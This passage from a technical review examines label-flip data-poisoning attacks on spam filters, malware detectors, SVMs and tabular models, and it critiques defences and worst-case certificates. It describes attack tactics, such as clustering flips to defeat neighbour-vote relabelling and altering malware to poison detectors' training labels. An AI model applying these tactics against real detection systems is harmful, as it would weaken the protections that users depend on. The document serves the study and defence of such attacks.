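On the five real datasets, the linear and RBF kernels performed similarly under attack, so these results give no general reason to prefer either. On the synthetic data with a straight boundary, by contrast, the attack had caused more error with the RBF kernel than with the linear one.

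Cross-validation on clean labels picked a C of 0.0078 for the linear SVM on dna and 64 for the RBF SVM on ijcnn1, about 8,000 times as much. No training example can have a weight above C, so a flipped label can affect the boundary much more in some of these SVMs than in others. If the error rises faster on one dataset than on another, the cause may be C rather than the data.

### Spam

Paudice and colleagues ran their greedy attack on three datasets: Spambase, breast cancer records, and the handwritten digits 1 and 7 from MNIST. The attacker had full knowledge of the target, a linear classifier trained with hinge loss on only 100 examples. Averaged over ten random splits, flipping 20 labels multiplied the error by 4.5 on Spambase, 2.8 on the cancer records and 6.0 on the digits.

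A multiple is hard to interpret without the starting error, which appears only in a graph. The attack multiplied the spam filter's error by 4.5, so if the resulting error was no worse than guessing (50%), the clean error was at most about 11%. The larger multiple for the digits may reflect only a lower starting error, not more damage.

The small training sets probably account for some of the harm. The digit classifier has 784 weights and only 100 training images, so it can in principle fit any set of labels, including false ones. The spam filter has 54 weights and the cancer classifier 30. The three multiples have the same order as the number of weights, as expected if classifiers with more freedom fit more of the false labels. But three datasets that differ in many other ways are weak evidence for this. Training the spam filter on 3,000 of the 4,100 available emails would have tested it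 directly.

Paudice and colleagues didn't compare their attack with random flips. Their experiment therefore shows that an attacker with full knowledge can severely damage a very small spam filter with 20 flips, but not how much of the damage came from choosing the labels well.

Other researchers attacked naive Bayes, a long-standing spam filtering method, to get more spam through without blocking more legitimate mail. Naive Bayes estimates how often each feature occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the estimates as if the features were independent. At a noise level of 20%, the false negative rate rose by about 20% on Spambase and on the Chinese collection TREC 2006c. On TREC 2007, the test error rose to nearly 30%.

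These figures can't be compared directly, because one is a change in the false negative rate and the other is an overall error rate. If the noise level is a share of the spam labels rather than all labels, 20% noise means flipping only about 8% of all labels on Spambase and 13% on the two TREC collections.

With mail this old, the experiments are poor evidence about a filter that a large provider trains today on millions of messages.

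### Windows malware and a problem with the test labels

Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2023), in *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector*, used a far larger dataset of 216,352 Windows files, 140,849 of them malicious, with 54 features per file. They trained eight kinds of classifier on 85% of the files and tested them on the rest. Then they flipped 10% and later 20% of the labels in each class at random, without using any knowledge of the classifiers, and retrained.

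Logistic regression's test accuracy fell from 92.3% to 83.3% and then to 77.6%. The accuracy of a k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which labels each file by a vote among the most similar training files, fell from 97.4% to 86.6% and then to 82.2%. Aryal and colleagues concluded that even the least sophisticated attack greatly reduces the performance of malware detectors.

They write that they left the test data alone, but their own scores suggest that the flips reached the test labels too. Precision is the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of positive cases it finds. Given the accuracy A, precision q and recall r, anyone can work out what share p of the test labels was positive:

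$$p=\frac{1-A}{1-2r+r/q}.$$

Without flips, the scores of all eight classifiers imply that about 35% of the test labels are positive. At 10% flips, all eight imply 38%. At 20%, seven imply 41%, and the eighth would too if its recall of 76.78% were a misprint for 67.78%. If the test labels were clean, this share would have stayed at 35%. Flipping 10% of each class in the test set would raise it to 0.9 × 35% + 0.1 × 65% = 38%, and flipping 20% would raise it to 41%. Both match the shares implied by the scores too closely to be a coincidence.

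Against false test labels, even an undamaged classifier loses accuracy. The table compares the reported scores of the two classifiers that did best on clean data with the scores they would have had if the flips had done them no harm at all and had only corrupted the test labels:

| Classifier | No flips, reported | 10% flips, reported | 10% flips, if unharmed | 20% flips, reported | 20% flips, if unharmed |
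|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.3% | 83.3% | 83.9% | 77.6% | 75.4% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 97.4% | 86.6% | 87.9% | 82.2% | 78.5% |

At 10% flips, nearly all of the apparent damage could come from the test labels. At 20%, both classifiers did better than undamaged ones should have. They may have learned to predict some of the false labels, which would mean that the flips weren't fully random, or the experiment may have another fault.

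The same calculation also shows that Aryal and colleagues misidentify the positive class in these scores. They describe it as the malware, but it must be the harmless files, because those make up 35% of the collection. Their recall therefore does not measure the share of malware caught.

Some of the other classifiers did badly before any attack. The decision tree was right on 99.96% of the training files but only 59.7% of the test files, which is worse than the 65% it would have scored by always answering "malware". Aryal and colleagues blame overfitting, since they had hardly tuned the classifiers. They may also have prepared the training and test files differently, because a random split of one collection rarely produces such a gap. The accuracy of the multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network, rose from 71.9% to 83.3% when they flipped 10% of the labels, but they ran the experiment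 only once at each budget, so we can't tell how much of the rise is due to chance.

The study shows what the experiment's code produced, but it doesn't provide a usable estimate of how much random label flips harm a Windows malware detector. Scoring the same trained classifiers against the original test labels would fix the main problem.

### Android malware

Taheri, Javidan and colleagues (2019), in *On Defending Against Label Flipping Attacks on Malware Detection Systems*, attacked a small convolutional neural network that classified Android apps. Their attacker sorts the training apps into two clusters by their features and flips the label of every app that fits its cluster badly. The silhouette value measures this fit by comparing an app's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the other one. The attacker needs the training features but no knowledge of the classifier.

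They ran the attack on three collections of apps, each with three kinds of features: the permissions an app requests, the system functions it calls (API calls), and the messages it can exchange with other components (intents). After the attack, the network passed these shares of the malware as harmless:

| Features | Drebin | Contagio | Genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | 10.7% | 6.7% | 6.0% |
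| API calls | 16.6% | 29.7% | 32.3% |
| Intents | 49.2% | 45.8% | 45.2% |

The intent features were the most vulnerable on all three collections, and Taheri and colleagues report that accuracy with these features fell by more than 20%. A later version of the paper covered several classifiers, and Pontes and colleagues report that accuracy in that version fell from about 98% to 83% on Drebin, from 98% to 75% on Contagio and from 99% to 72% on Genome.

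The attack has no fixed budget, and Taheri and colleagues don't say how many labels it flipped. The share could have been 2% on one collection and 30% on another. They also didn't compare the attack with random flips. So the experiment shows that an attacker with no access to the classifier can make it miss a lot of malware, but not whether this takes a few well-chosen flips or many ordinary ones.

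Taheri and colleagues also use a nonstandard formula for the area under the curve (AUC). For a classifier with a single threshold, the usual formula averages the share of malware caught and the share of harmless apps passed. They use precision in place of the share of malware caught, so missed malware hardly affects the result. With intent features on Genome, the attacked network missed 45.2% of the malware but still had an AUC of 94.3% by their formula.

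Pontes and colleagues gave the clustering attack a fixed budget and compared it with a random attack and an entropy attack. They used seven Android datasets, three classifiers (an SVM, a decision tree and a random forest) and budgets from 5% to 30%. In the random attack, the attacker relabels randomly chosen malicious apps as harmless. In the entropy attack, which comes from the work on naive Bayes spam filters, the attacker scores each malicious app by its features and relabels the apps with the lowest scores, which Pontes and colleagues consider most similar to harmless apps.

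They measured damage by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0 for one that guesses:

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

Here TP and TN are the numbers of malicious and harmless apps classified correctly, FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of malicious apps missed. Pontes and colleagues print a plus sign in the numerator where there should be a minus. This seems to be a typo, because the MCC they report for the SVM on AndroCrawl v1, 0.9095, matches what the correct formula gives for their listed precision and recall.

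Random and entropy flips both change only malware labels, and in equal numbers, so they can be compared directly. On six of the seven datasets, flipping 30% of the malware labels at random lowered the SVM's MCC by only 0.02 to 0.04, while entropy flips lowered it by 0.14 to 0.25. The random forest's MCC fell by 0.07 to 0.11 with random flips and by 0.15 to 0.26 with entropy flips. The decision tree's fell by 0.12 to 0.18 with random flips and by 0.15 to 0.25 with entropy flips. Entropy flips therefore harmed the three classifiers about equally, although the SVM had looked by far the most robust under random flips.

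On the seventh dataset, Adroit, flipping 30% of the malware labels by the entropy method lowered the MCC by 0.03 at most. Flipping the same number at random raised the random forest's MCC from 0.60 to 0.75 and barely changed the other two classifiers' scores. The many duplicates in Adroit may partly explain these results.

Pontes and colleagues conclude that the clustering attack is the most effective of the three. But they gave it a much larger budget. A 30% budget means 30% of the malware labels for the other two attacks and 30% of all labels for the clustering attack. On AndroCrawl v1, where only 10.5% of the apps are malicious, the clustering attack flips more than nine times as many labels. The next table gives the SVM's MCC and matches the budgets as closely as the published results allow:

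| Dataset | No flips | Random, 30% of malware labels | Entropy, 30% of malware labels | Same budget as a share of all labels | Clustering, nearest budget tested | Clustering, 30% of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroCrawl v1 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 3.2% | 0.84 (5%) | 0.05 |
| AndroCrawl v2 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 3.2% | 0.67 (5%) | 0.17 |
| DefenseDroid | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 15.0% | 0.58 (15%) | 0.32 |
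| Drebin-215 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 11.1% | 0.82 (10%) | 0.38 |
| KronoDroid, real devices | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 15.9% | 0.67 (15%) | 0.43 |
| KronoDroid, emulator | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 13.5% | 0.65 (15%) | 0.35 |

With similar numbers of flips, neither attack is clearly stronger. The entropy attack does more harm on AndroCrawl v1 with fewer flips, and on Drebin-215 with a slightly larger budget. The clustering attack does more harm on DefenseDroid with an equal budget, and the two do almost equal harm on the KronoDroid apps from real devices. On the other two datasets, scores are lower under the clustering attack, but it also flips more labels.

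The label counts help explain the collapse to 0.05 on AndroCrawl v1. The full dataset has 10,170 malicious apps, and 30% of all its labels is about 29,000, so most of the flips must relabel harmless apps as malware. Afterwards, at most about a quarter of the apps labelled malicious really are malicious, and a classifier can hardly learn what malware looks like from such a set.

Pontes and colleagues also give the number of malicious apps missed by one classifier, a random forest. Before the attack, it missed 131 of the 5,560 in Drebin-215, a false negative rate of 2.4%. It missed 186 after 5% of the malware labels were flipped at random, and 872, or 15.7%, after 30% were flipped. A lower threshold for flagging apps might undo part of that increase, but the published tables don't include enough information to check.

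The paper's text and tables disagree in places, and the tables are safer to rely on. For example, the text gives a fall in the SVM's MCC from 0.963 to 0.754 under entropy flips for AndroCrawl v1, but in the tables those figures belong to Drebin-215. The text also describes Drebin-215 as the dataset whose scores fell least. Drebin-215 usually had the highest scores after the attack, but it also started highest, and the SVM's MCC fell less on both versions of AndroCrawl under random and entropy flips. The tables give one figure for each setting and no measure of spread, so small differences may be due to chance.

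### When another classifier supplies the wrong labels

In May 2026, Košťál and Jureček studied one way false labels can enter malware data without anyone tampering with stored labels. They used automatic tools to alter Windows malware so that a detector trained on EMBER 2018 would classify it as harmless, while trying to keep the malware working. They then assumed that a defender collects such files in the wild and labels them with another classifier. Whenever that classifier also mistakes an altered file for a harmless one, a false label enters the next training set.

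The researchers varied the share of training files that were altered, from 0.1% to 20%, and the fraction τ of those altered files that had false labels, from 0 to 1. For each of two malware collections, they trained 99 detectors, one for each combination of these two values. The detectors were gradient-boosted trees, which add small decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

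On the collection sorted by malware family, the detector trained without altered files classified 26.1% of the altered test malware as harmless. When altered files, all falsely labelled, made up 0.5% of the training data, the detector classified 92.8% of the altered test malware as harmless. The F1 score on ordinary test files was 0.996 in both cases, so a defender who checked only those files would not have noticed the difference.

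The altered files could also help the defender. When none or a tenth of them had false labels, the detector usually caught more altered malware than before, because it had mostly learned from correctly labelled examples. Once a fifth had false labels, it caught clearly less, whatever the share of altered files. The smallest share tested was 0.1%, so a fifth of those files amounts to two false labels in every 10,000. On the second collection, sorted by malware type, up to a fifth of the labels could be wrong before the altered files did harm.

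These experiments add files with altered features, so they do not strictly measure the effect of label flips. They resemble the attack on a spam campaign, where all the false labels are on one recognisable kind of case. The same tools produced the altered training and test files, and the detector probably learned to treat traces of those tools as signs of harmless software. An attacker who scattered the same number of false labels over unrelated malware would probably fall well short of 92.8%.

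The detector in the headline result was also weak. The family collection covers only 17 families, and many of its files are alike. Without poisoning, the detector trained on it caught only 27.5% of the malware in the type collection. A detector trained on the type collection caught 87.7% of the malware in the family collection, but even before poisoning it let through 72.9% of the altered malware, which leaves less room for an attack to make things worse. Košťál and Jureček also lacked the dates on which files first appeared, so they couldn't respect time order when tuning. They later found faulty files from one of the tools, but expect these had little effect.

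### Network traffic

In November 2026, Nassiri and colleagues tested TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, two pretrained models for tabular data. Such models make predictions using a set of labelled rows called the context, so false labels there can do harm immediately, without any further training. The context had 2,000 rows, half of them malicious, and the attacker relabelled some of the malicious rows as benign. The researchers tested each setting on 1,000 rows and repeated it five times.

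Both models kept an accuracy above 99% on CIC-IDS2017 when the attacker flipped up to 10%. At 20% they differed:

| Model | CIC-IDS2017, accuracy at 20% flips | N-BaIoT, accuracy at 20% flips |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 98.9% (standard deviation 0.3 points) | 99.6% (0.1) |
| TabICL | 88.2% (7.3) | 86.9% (6.1) |

TabICL's accuracy on CIC-IDS2017 had a standard deviation of 7.3 points over five runs, which gives a 95% interval of about 79% to 97% for its average. The size of its accuracy loss is therefore very uncertain. The conclusion that TabICL loses more than TabPFN-2.5 is fairly well supported, since it did so by a wide margin on both datasets.

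An ideal learner would have lost very little accuracy on these datasets because the two classes hardly overlap. Even if an attacker flips 40% of the malware labels, the ideal learner still flags every row whose true probability of being malicious exceeds 83%. TabPFN-2.5 did nearly as well. The same flips could do more harm on traffic where the classes overlap.

The number of labels the attacker flipped isn't entirely clear. Nassiri and colleagues describe relabelling a fraction of the malicious rows, so 20% would be 200 flips. But in their backdoor experiments, a budget of 0.5% means 10 of the 2,000 rows. On that scale, 20% would be 400 flips, or 40% of the malicious rows. They also report only overall accuracy for this attack. If half the test rows were malicious and all of TabICL's errors on CIC-IDS2017 were malicious rows classified as benign, it missed nearly a quarter of the malicious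 rows.

As a control, Nassiri and colleagues trained XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient-boosted trees, on clean labels. Its average accuracy stayed at 99.8% at every budget, which confirms that the damage to the other two models came through the context. The result does not show how accurate XGBoost would be if it were trained on flipped labels.

### What is comparable across the studies

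| Study | Data | Target | Flips | Main result | Random flips for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Five general benchmarks, 500 training examples each | SVMs | 20% of all labels, chosen with full knowledge | Error near 50%, against 30% at most for simple rules | Yes |
| Paudice and colleagues | Spambase, 100 training emails | Linear classifier | 20% of all labels, chosen with full knowledge | Error multiplied by 4.5 | No |
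| Aryal and colleagues | 216,352 Windows files | Eight classifiers | 20% of each class, random | Accuracy fell for most, but the test labels appear to be false too | Random flips only |
| Taheri and colleagues | Drebin, Contagio, Genome | Convolutional network | Number not given, chosen by clustering | 6% to 49% of malware missed | No |
| Pontes and colleagues | Seven Android datasets | SVM, decision tree, random forest | 30% of malware labels, or 30% of all labels for clustering | SVM on Drebin-215: MCC from 0.96 to 0.93 (random), 0.75 (entropy) or 0.38 (clustering) | Yes, one-way |
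| Košťál and Jureček | Windows malware from 17 families | Gradient-boosted trees | Altered files with false labels, 0.5% of training data | Altered malware passed: from 26.1% to 92.8% | No |
| Nassiri and colleagues | CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT, 2,000 labelled rows | TabPFN-2.5, TabICL | 20%, malicious to benign | Accuracy on CIC-IDS2017 of 98.9% and 88.2% | No separate baseline |

Comparisons are reliable only within a study, where the data, the target and the number of flips stay the same. There are three such comparisons. Xiao and colleagues compare chosen flips with simple ones, Pontes and colleagues compare entropy-based flips with random ones, and the third comparison is between TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL. In the first two, the choice of labels to flip matters a great deal for an SVM, although Xiao and colleagues' attacker knew the classifier and the entropy attacker used only the training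 data.

Comparing rows of the table is much riskier, even where two studies seem to overlap. Taheri and colleagues used the clustering attack on apps from Drebin, as did Pontes and colleagues, but the two studies used different features, classifiers and measures, and the budget in the first is unknown. A 20% budget is 20 labels for Paudice and colleagues, 100 for Xiao and colleagues and about 37,000 for Aryal and colleagues. For Nassiri and colleagues, it could be 200 or 400.

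The measures can't be converted into each other without more data, because a fall in MCC from 0.96 to 0.75 could come from missed malware, false alarms or both. Pontes and colleagues have published their code and their results on other measures, so anyone could work out false negative rates for all seven datasets. None of these seven studies tested flips chosen by a search like Xiao and colleagues' on malware. The most useful new experiment would run Xiao and colleagues' attacks on a few thousand files from EMBER2024, alongside random flips in the same direction, and keep the test labels clean.

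## Testing defences and bounding the worst case

Most of the classifiers in these experiments had no defence. A defender could correct suspicious labels before training, or train in a way that gives each label less influence. Either defence can make the classifier worse when nobody attacks it, so a test has to measure the defence's effect both with and without an attack.

### What a test has to measure

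Suppose a spam filter has these test errors when the attacker may flip 20 labels (the figures are invented):

| | No flips | Flips chosen against the undefended filter | Flips chosen against the defended filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the defence | 3% | 20% | not needed |
| With the defence | 4% | 6% | 15% |

Without an attack, the defence raises the filter's error by one percentage point. Under attack, it appears to reduce error by 14 points in a static test, where the experimenter reuses the flips that damaged the undefended filter. The reduction is only 5 points in an adaptive test, where the attacker knows about the defence and picks flips to get around it.

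The difference can change the defender's decision. If the defence costs c points without an attack and saves b points under one, it lowers the expected error only when the probability of an attack exceeds

$$\frac{c}{b+c}.$$

On the static figures the defence is worthwhile if an attack is more than 7% likely. On the adaptive figures the threshold is 17%.

An adaptive attacker can search by trial and retraining as before, but has to run the defence in every trial before measuring the error. If the defence involves random choices, the attacker should average the error over several runs. The experimenter should also keep the static flips in the comparison, because a poor adaptive search can find a less harmful set of flips than the static attack did.

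*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* shows that an adaptive test can change which defence looks better. Its attacker flips labels to plant a backdoor that makes an image classifier label dogs as cats. One defence, the prototype check, compares each image with the average image of its labelled class. Another, the neighbourhood check, looks at the labels of the most similar images. In a static test, deleting the most suspicious images left the backdoor working on 26% of the test dogs with the prototype check and 54% with the neighbourhood check. The attacker then chose flips to evade the prototype check, which caught only 1.4% of them, while the neighbourhood check caught 58.5%. The neighbourhood check was also harder to evade when targeted directly. The attacker could find only 5 flips that stayed below its threshold, compared with 579 for the prototype check.

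But the share of flips caught is a poor measure of protection. In another of these adaptive tests, one check caught 45% of the flips and the other caught 28%. After retraining, the backdoor still worked on 22% and 24% of the test dogs respectively, a difference too small to tell from chance with three runs. To measure protection, the experimenter has to retrain the classifier on the cleaned data and measure its errors.

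### Correcting the kernel

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov proposed a defence in the same 2011 paper as their label-flip attack. The defender assumes that each training label is independently wrong with probability μ, and trains the SVM on an average over all the ways the labels could be wrong.

When an SVM solves for the weights $\alpha_i$, the labels enter its objective only through the products $y_iy_j\,k(x_i,x_j)$. Such a product has the right sign if both labels are correct or both are false, and the wrong sign otherwise. Its average is therefore

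$$\bar Q_{ij}=(1-2\mu)^2\,y_iy_j\,k(x_i,x_j)\quad\text{for } i\ne j,\qquad \bar Q_{ii}=k(x_i,x_i).$$

At μ = 0.15 the off-diagonal entries shrink to 49% of their size, while the diagonal entries stay the same because a label multiplied by itself is always 1. This has the same effect as penalizing the squares of the examples' weights, so the SVM spreads its weight over many examples and relies less on any one of them.

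The defender has to choose μ, but can't do so by cross-validation. If the labels are clean, cross-validation will tend to select a μ near zero, which gives no protection against a later attack. If they aren't, the held-out labels contain flips too. Even when the flips are random, the defender can't tell from the measured error how many labels are false. A measured error of 14% could come from a classifier with a true error of 5% when 10% of the labels are false, or from one with a true error of 10% when 5% are. The better classifier still has the lower expected measured error under random flips, but flips chosen by an attacker can reverse the order, as they can when a defender tunes C on tainted labels.

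Researchers have therefore set μ by hand. In *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2020) fixed it at 0.15 and tested the correction on six datasets with five attacks, flipping from 0 to 30% of the labels. The corrected SVM's error, averaged over all the flip rates, was higher than an ordinary SVM's in 24 of the 30 combinations of dataset and attack. It was higher on all six datasets even with random flips, the kind the correction was designed for. On handwritten digits, the average error under random flips was 5.2% for the corrected SVM and 0.6% for the ordinary one.

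That is strong evidence against using the correction with a fixed μ of 0.15, but it has weaknesses. The average includes the runs with no flips, so it combines any error the defence adds when labels are clean with any error it removes when they are flipped. Weerasinghe and colleagues also compared the correction with their own defence, which they calibrated using examples they knew to be flipped. Some of the figures also look wrong, because the corrected SVM has exactly the same average error under alfa and alfa-tilt on two datasets (17.00% on one and 33.41% on the other). Three of its six wins depend on these repeated figures.

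*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) tested the correction with μ set to the share of labels flipped, which no real defender would know. The results were still mixed. On a synthetic dataset of two interlocking crescents, the correction raised accuracy under alfa-tilt from 88.6% to 93.0% with 10% of the labels flipped. Against flips far from the boundary, it lowered accuracy at most of the budgets tested.

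### Letting the neighbours vote

Paudice and colleagues correct the labels before training. For each example, the defender finds the k other examples with the most similar features. If at least a fraction t of these neighbours have the same label, the defender gives the example that label. Harmful flips often affect examples far from the decision boundary, where most neighbours are correctly labelled members of the same true class, so this rule can restore the original label.

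In the main experiment, t was 0.5. With two classes, the majority always has at least half the votes, so the defence ignores each example's own label and replaces it with the majority label of its neighbours. This works well against scattered flips. If 20% of the labels in an all-spam region are flipped at random and k is 9, only about 2% of the messages there have mostly mislabelled neighbours.

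An attacker who knows the rule can concentrate the flips instead. For example, suppose k = 9 and the training set contains ten nearly identical messages, far from all others. If the attacker flips six of their labels, each of the four untouched messages has six neighbours with false labels, so the defence makes its label false too. Each flipped message has five neighbours with false labels, so its label stays false, and the six flips produce ten false labels. In a training set of 100 with three such groups, the attacker could turn 18 flips into 30 false labels.

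Paudice and colleagues applied the defence to flips that their greedy attack had chosen against an undefended classifier, so they didn't test such an attacker. With 20 of the 100 training labels flipped, the error was about the same as on clean data for Spambase and the cancer records, and slightly higher for the digits. The defence also slightly raised the error when there was no attack, probably because it relabelled some genuine examples.

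The defender in this experiment chose k using 100 validation examples with trusted labels, which is as many examples as the training set contains. A defender with that many trusted examples could throw away the tainted data and train on the trusted examples instead, which should give roughly the error of a clean training set. Paudice and colleagues don't report that comparison, so their experiment doesn't show that relabelling is better than this much simpler defence. The best k also depends on the attack. A larger k worked better with many flips, and a smaller one with few or none.

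An adaptive test that runs the greedy search with the relabelling inside every trial could make the defence look stronger than it is. The neighbours' vote usually reverses a single flip, so nearly every first flip looks useless and the search has nothing to guide it. The attacker should try flipping whole groups of neighbouring examples at once.

Bal and colleagues tested relabelling on other data, with t between 0.75 and 0.95. On handwritten digits with 10% of the labels flipped, it raised an SVM's accuracy from 92.0% to 97.7%. On film reviews with 40% flipped, it lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 70.6%. The falsely labelled reviews probably formed clusters, which led the defence to give false labels to correctly labelled reviews nearby. Paudice and colleagues had already found that a high t weakens the defence, so these experiments don't directly test their version.

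### Training against an attacker

Bal and colleagues call their own defence FLORAL. It trains an SVM while a simulated attacker keeps changing the labels. Each round has three steps:

1. Rank the training examples by their current weights $\alpha_i$ and take the heaviest ones.
2. Flip the labels of a random half of these, for this round only.
3. Move all the weights a small step towards a solution for the changed labels, keeping each one between 0 and C.

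The simulated attacker keeps flipping the labels of the examples with the most weight, so the SVM can't come to depend on a few examples. The same step can undo a real attack. A label that the real attacker flipped often contradicts the rest of the data, so its example tends to get a high weight, and the simulated attacker then flips the label back. On the crescents, FLORAL corrected 25% to 35% of the false labels.

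The table gives final accuracy on the crescents, averaged over five runs with 500 training examples. The attacker flips the labels of the examples farthest from the boundary of a linear classifier.

| Labels flipped | Ordinary SVM | Kernel correction | Relabelling | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.8% | 94.0% | 88.1% | 96.6% |
| 5% | 95.7% | 94.0% | 88.1% | 96.6% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 86.8% | 89.4% | 90.7% |
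| 15% | 82.3% | 82.9% | 82.3% | 91.7% |
| 20% | 77.1% | 75.8% | 77.1% | 86.5% |
| 25% | 71.7% | 69.3% | 72.1% | 76.8% |

FLORAL loses almost no accuracy without an attack and gains more than nine points when 15% or 20% of the labels are false. Against alfa-tilt with 25% of the labels flipped, it kept 82.4% accuracy, while the ordinary SVM fell to 72.2%. The gains with fewer false labels are less certain. FLORAL's accuracy is higher at 15% flips than at 10%, so differences of a point may well be chance. Bal and colleagues tried several sizes for the simulated attack and reported the best. A real defender would have to guess the best size, which grows with the number of false labels.

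On film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, FLORAL reached 86.4% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that Bal and colleagues trained further on the same labels. However, an ordinary SVM using features from RoBERTa reached 85.8%, so FLORAL accounts for only about half a point of the nine-point gap. It is also unclear whether those features came from a copy of RoBERTa trained on the correct labels. If so, all the SVMs benefited from correct labels that no defender would have.

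Features learned from correct labels can make false labels much easier to detect. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* measured how often a neighbourhood check ranked a random false label as more suspicious than a random correct one. The check did so 55% of the time, hardly better than chance, when it used features from a network trained on the tainted labels, and 99.5% of the time when the same network was trained on correct labels.

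None of the attacks in these tests was designed to get around FLORAL. Bal and colleagues acknowledge that the defence may do less well under other attacks, although they describe it as a defence against the strongest possible attacker. The simulated attacker isn't the strongest, because it targets the examples with the most weight, while a real attacker can do a lot of damage by flipping the labels of examples with no weight. Bal and colleagues prove that the training converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium, but this doesn't limit the error of the resulting classifier.

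An adaptive test is practical on the crescents. An attacker who chose 25 flips, trying 50 random candidates for each, would train FLORAL 1,250 times. Using three random seeds for each candidate would bring the total to 3,750.

### Voting over separate partitions

Even if FLORAL survived that test, a better attack might still succeed. Only a certificate can rule this out. A certificate is a proof that a given prediction can't change if the attacker flips at most r training labels.

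Levine and Feizi proposed one of the simplest defences that bound the worst case in 2021. The defender divides the training data into, say, 1,000 partitions, trains a separate classifier on each, and lets them vote on every new case. The division must depend only on the features, so that flipping a label can't move an example to another partition. Each flip then affects only one classifier and can change at most one vote on each case.

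Suppose 700 classifiers vote "spam" and 300 vote "legitimate". A flip can at best turn one spam vote into a legitimate one, which reduces the lead of 400 by two. After 200 flips the vote could be tied at 500 each. Whether the prediction survives depends on the rule for ties. If $n_1$ is the winner's number of votes and $n_2$ the runner-up's, the number of flips that can't change the result is

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-\tau}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

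where τ is 0 if the winner also wins ties and 1 if the runner-up does. The certificate covers 200 flips in the first case and 199 in the second.

The formula is conservative because it assumes that one well-chosen flip can change any classifier's vote. That may be realistic when 50,000 training examples are split 1,000 ways and each classifier learns from only 50 labels. With ten partitions, each classifier learns from 5,000 labels, and changing its vote probably takes many flips. The formula doesn't account for this, so it can never certify more than five flips with ten partitions, or more than 500 flips with 1,000 partitions.

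*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (April 2026) removes the assumption. It first calculates how many flips each classifier can withstand, then finds the fewest flips that would overturn the vote. Suppose ten classifiers vote 8 to 2 and the winner also wins ties. The simple formula certifies three flips. But the attacker has to change four votes, and if the four easiest to change take 30, 40, 50 and 70 flips, the prediction is safe against 189.

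On CIFAR-10, with strongly regularised classifiers, this method certified a median of 219 flips with ten partitions and 173 with 1,000. The median is over correctly classified test images. On MNIST it certified 356 flips with 12 partitions and 82 with 1,200. So a defender doesn't necessarily need hundreds of classifiers to get a strong guarantee. But when regularisation was weak, adding partitions at first increased the number of certified flips.

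In several of the paper's comparisons, a single classifier trained on all the data had a higher certified accuracy than the voting system. Certified accuracy at r flips is the share of test cases that a classifier gets right no matter which r training labels are flipped. On two MNIST digits, a single classifier's certified accuracy was still close to 80% at a number of flips where the best voting system's had fallen to zero.

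### Exact certificates and their assumptions

Certifying a single classifier exactly requires solving the attacker's nested problem. Sabanayagam and colleagues do this for SVMs by replacing the inner training step with the conditions that any solution to it must satisfy. This produces a single optimisation problem with three binary variables for each training label. A solver can find the exact answer, but the time it takes can grow exponentially with the number of labels.

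They used the method on networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations, and trained most of these networks on ten labels per class. With two classes, there are 20 labels and about a million ways to assign them. A program that trains an SVM in a millisecond could try them all in 17 minutes, and the results would be useful for checking certificate code.

The method applies to a neural network only if the network is very wide. An infinitely wide network, trained with a suitable loss, makes the same predictions as an SVM with a particular kernel, so a certificate for the SVM is also one for the network. For a network whose narrowest layer has w units, the outputs differ from the SVM's by an amount that shrinks in proportion to

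$$\frac{\ln w}{\sqrt w},$$

with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows. This shrinks slowly. Starting from 512 units, making it ten times smaller takes a network nearly 400 times as wide. For a network of ordinary width, the certificate is therefore an approximation and not a proof.

The 2026 paper scales to all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 by making the SVM simpler. If C is small enough, every training example gets the full weight C whatever its label. This is guaranteed when

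$$\max_i\sum_{j=1}^{n}|k(x_i,x_j)|\;\le\;\frac1C .$$

The SVM, which has no offset b here, then classifies a new case by the sign of $\sum_i y_i\,k(x,x_i)$, a vote in which similar examples count for more. Flipping an example's label changes this sum by a fixed amount, twice its similarity to the new case, so the attacker can find the smallest successful attack by sorting, as in the earlier example.

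With this method, some CIFAR-10 predictions stayed certified for up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. But the method requires a small C. If the average similarity between examples is 0.1, C can be at most 0.02 with 500 examples and 0.0002 with 50,000. By comparison, cross-validation chose a C of 64 for one of Xiao and colleagues' RBF classifiers trained on 500 examples. The certificate may therefore apply to a less accurate classifier than the one the defender would otherwise use, so the experimenter should report the accuracy of both.

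### Bracketing the worst case

An attack and a certificate for the same classifier and data give a lower and an upper limit on the worst case. Let $A(L)$ be the certified accuracy at L flips. Every other test case could be an error, so on that test set

$$E_{\text{attack}}(L)\;\le\;E^*(L)\;\le\;1-A(L).$$

Suppose a filter trained on clean labels classifies 950 of 1,000 test emails correctly, and certificates guarantee that 700 of those stay correct under any 20 label flips. If the best known attack with 20 flips makes the filter misclassify 180 emails, the worst-case error for 20 flips is between 18% and 30%.

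The gap of 12 points can have three causes. The attack may have missed the worst set of flips, or the certificate may be too cautious, as with the voting formula. Even if both are perfect, a gap can remain because each email's certificate is computed as if the attacker uses all 20 flips on that email, while a real attacker has to choose one set of 20 flips for the whole test set.

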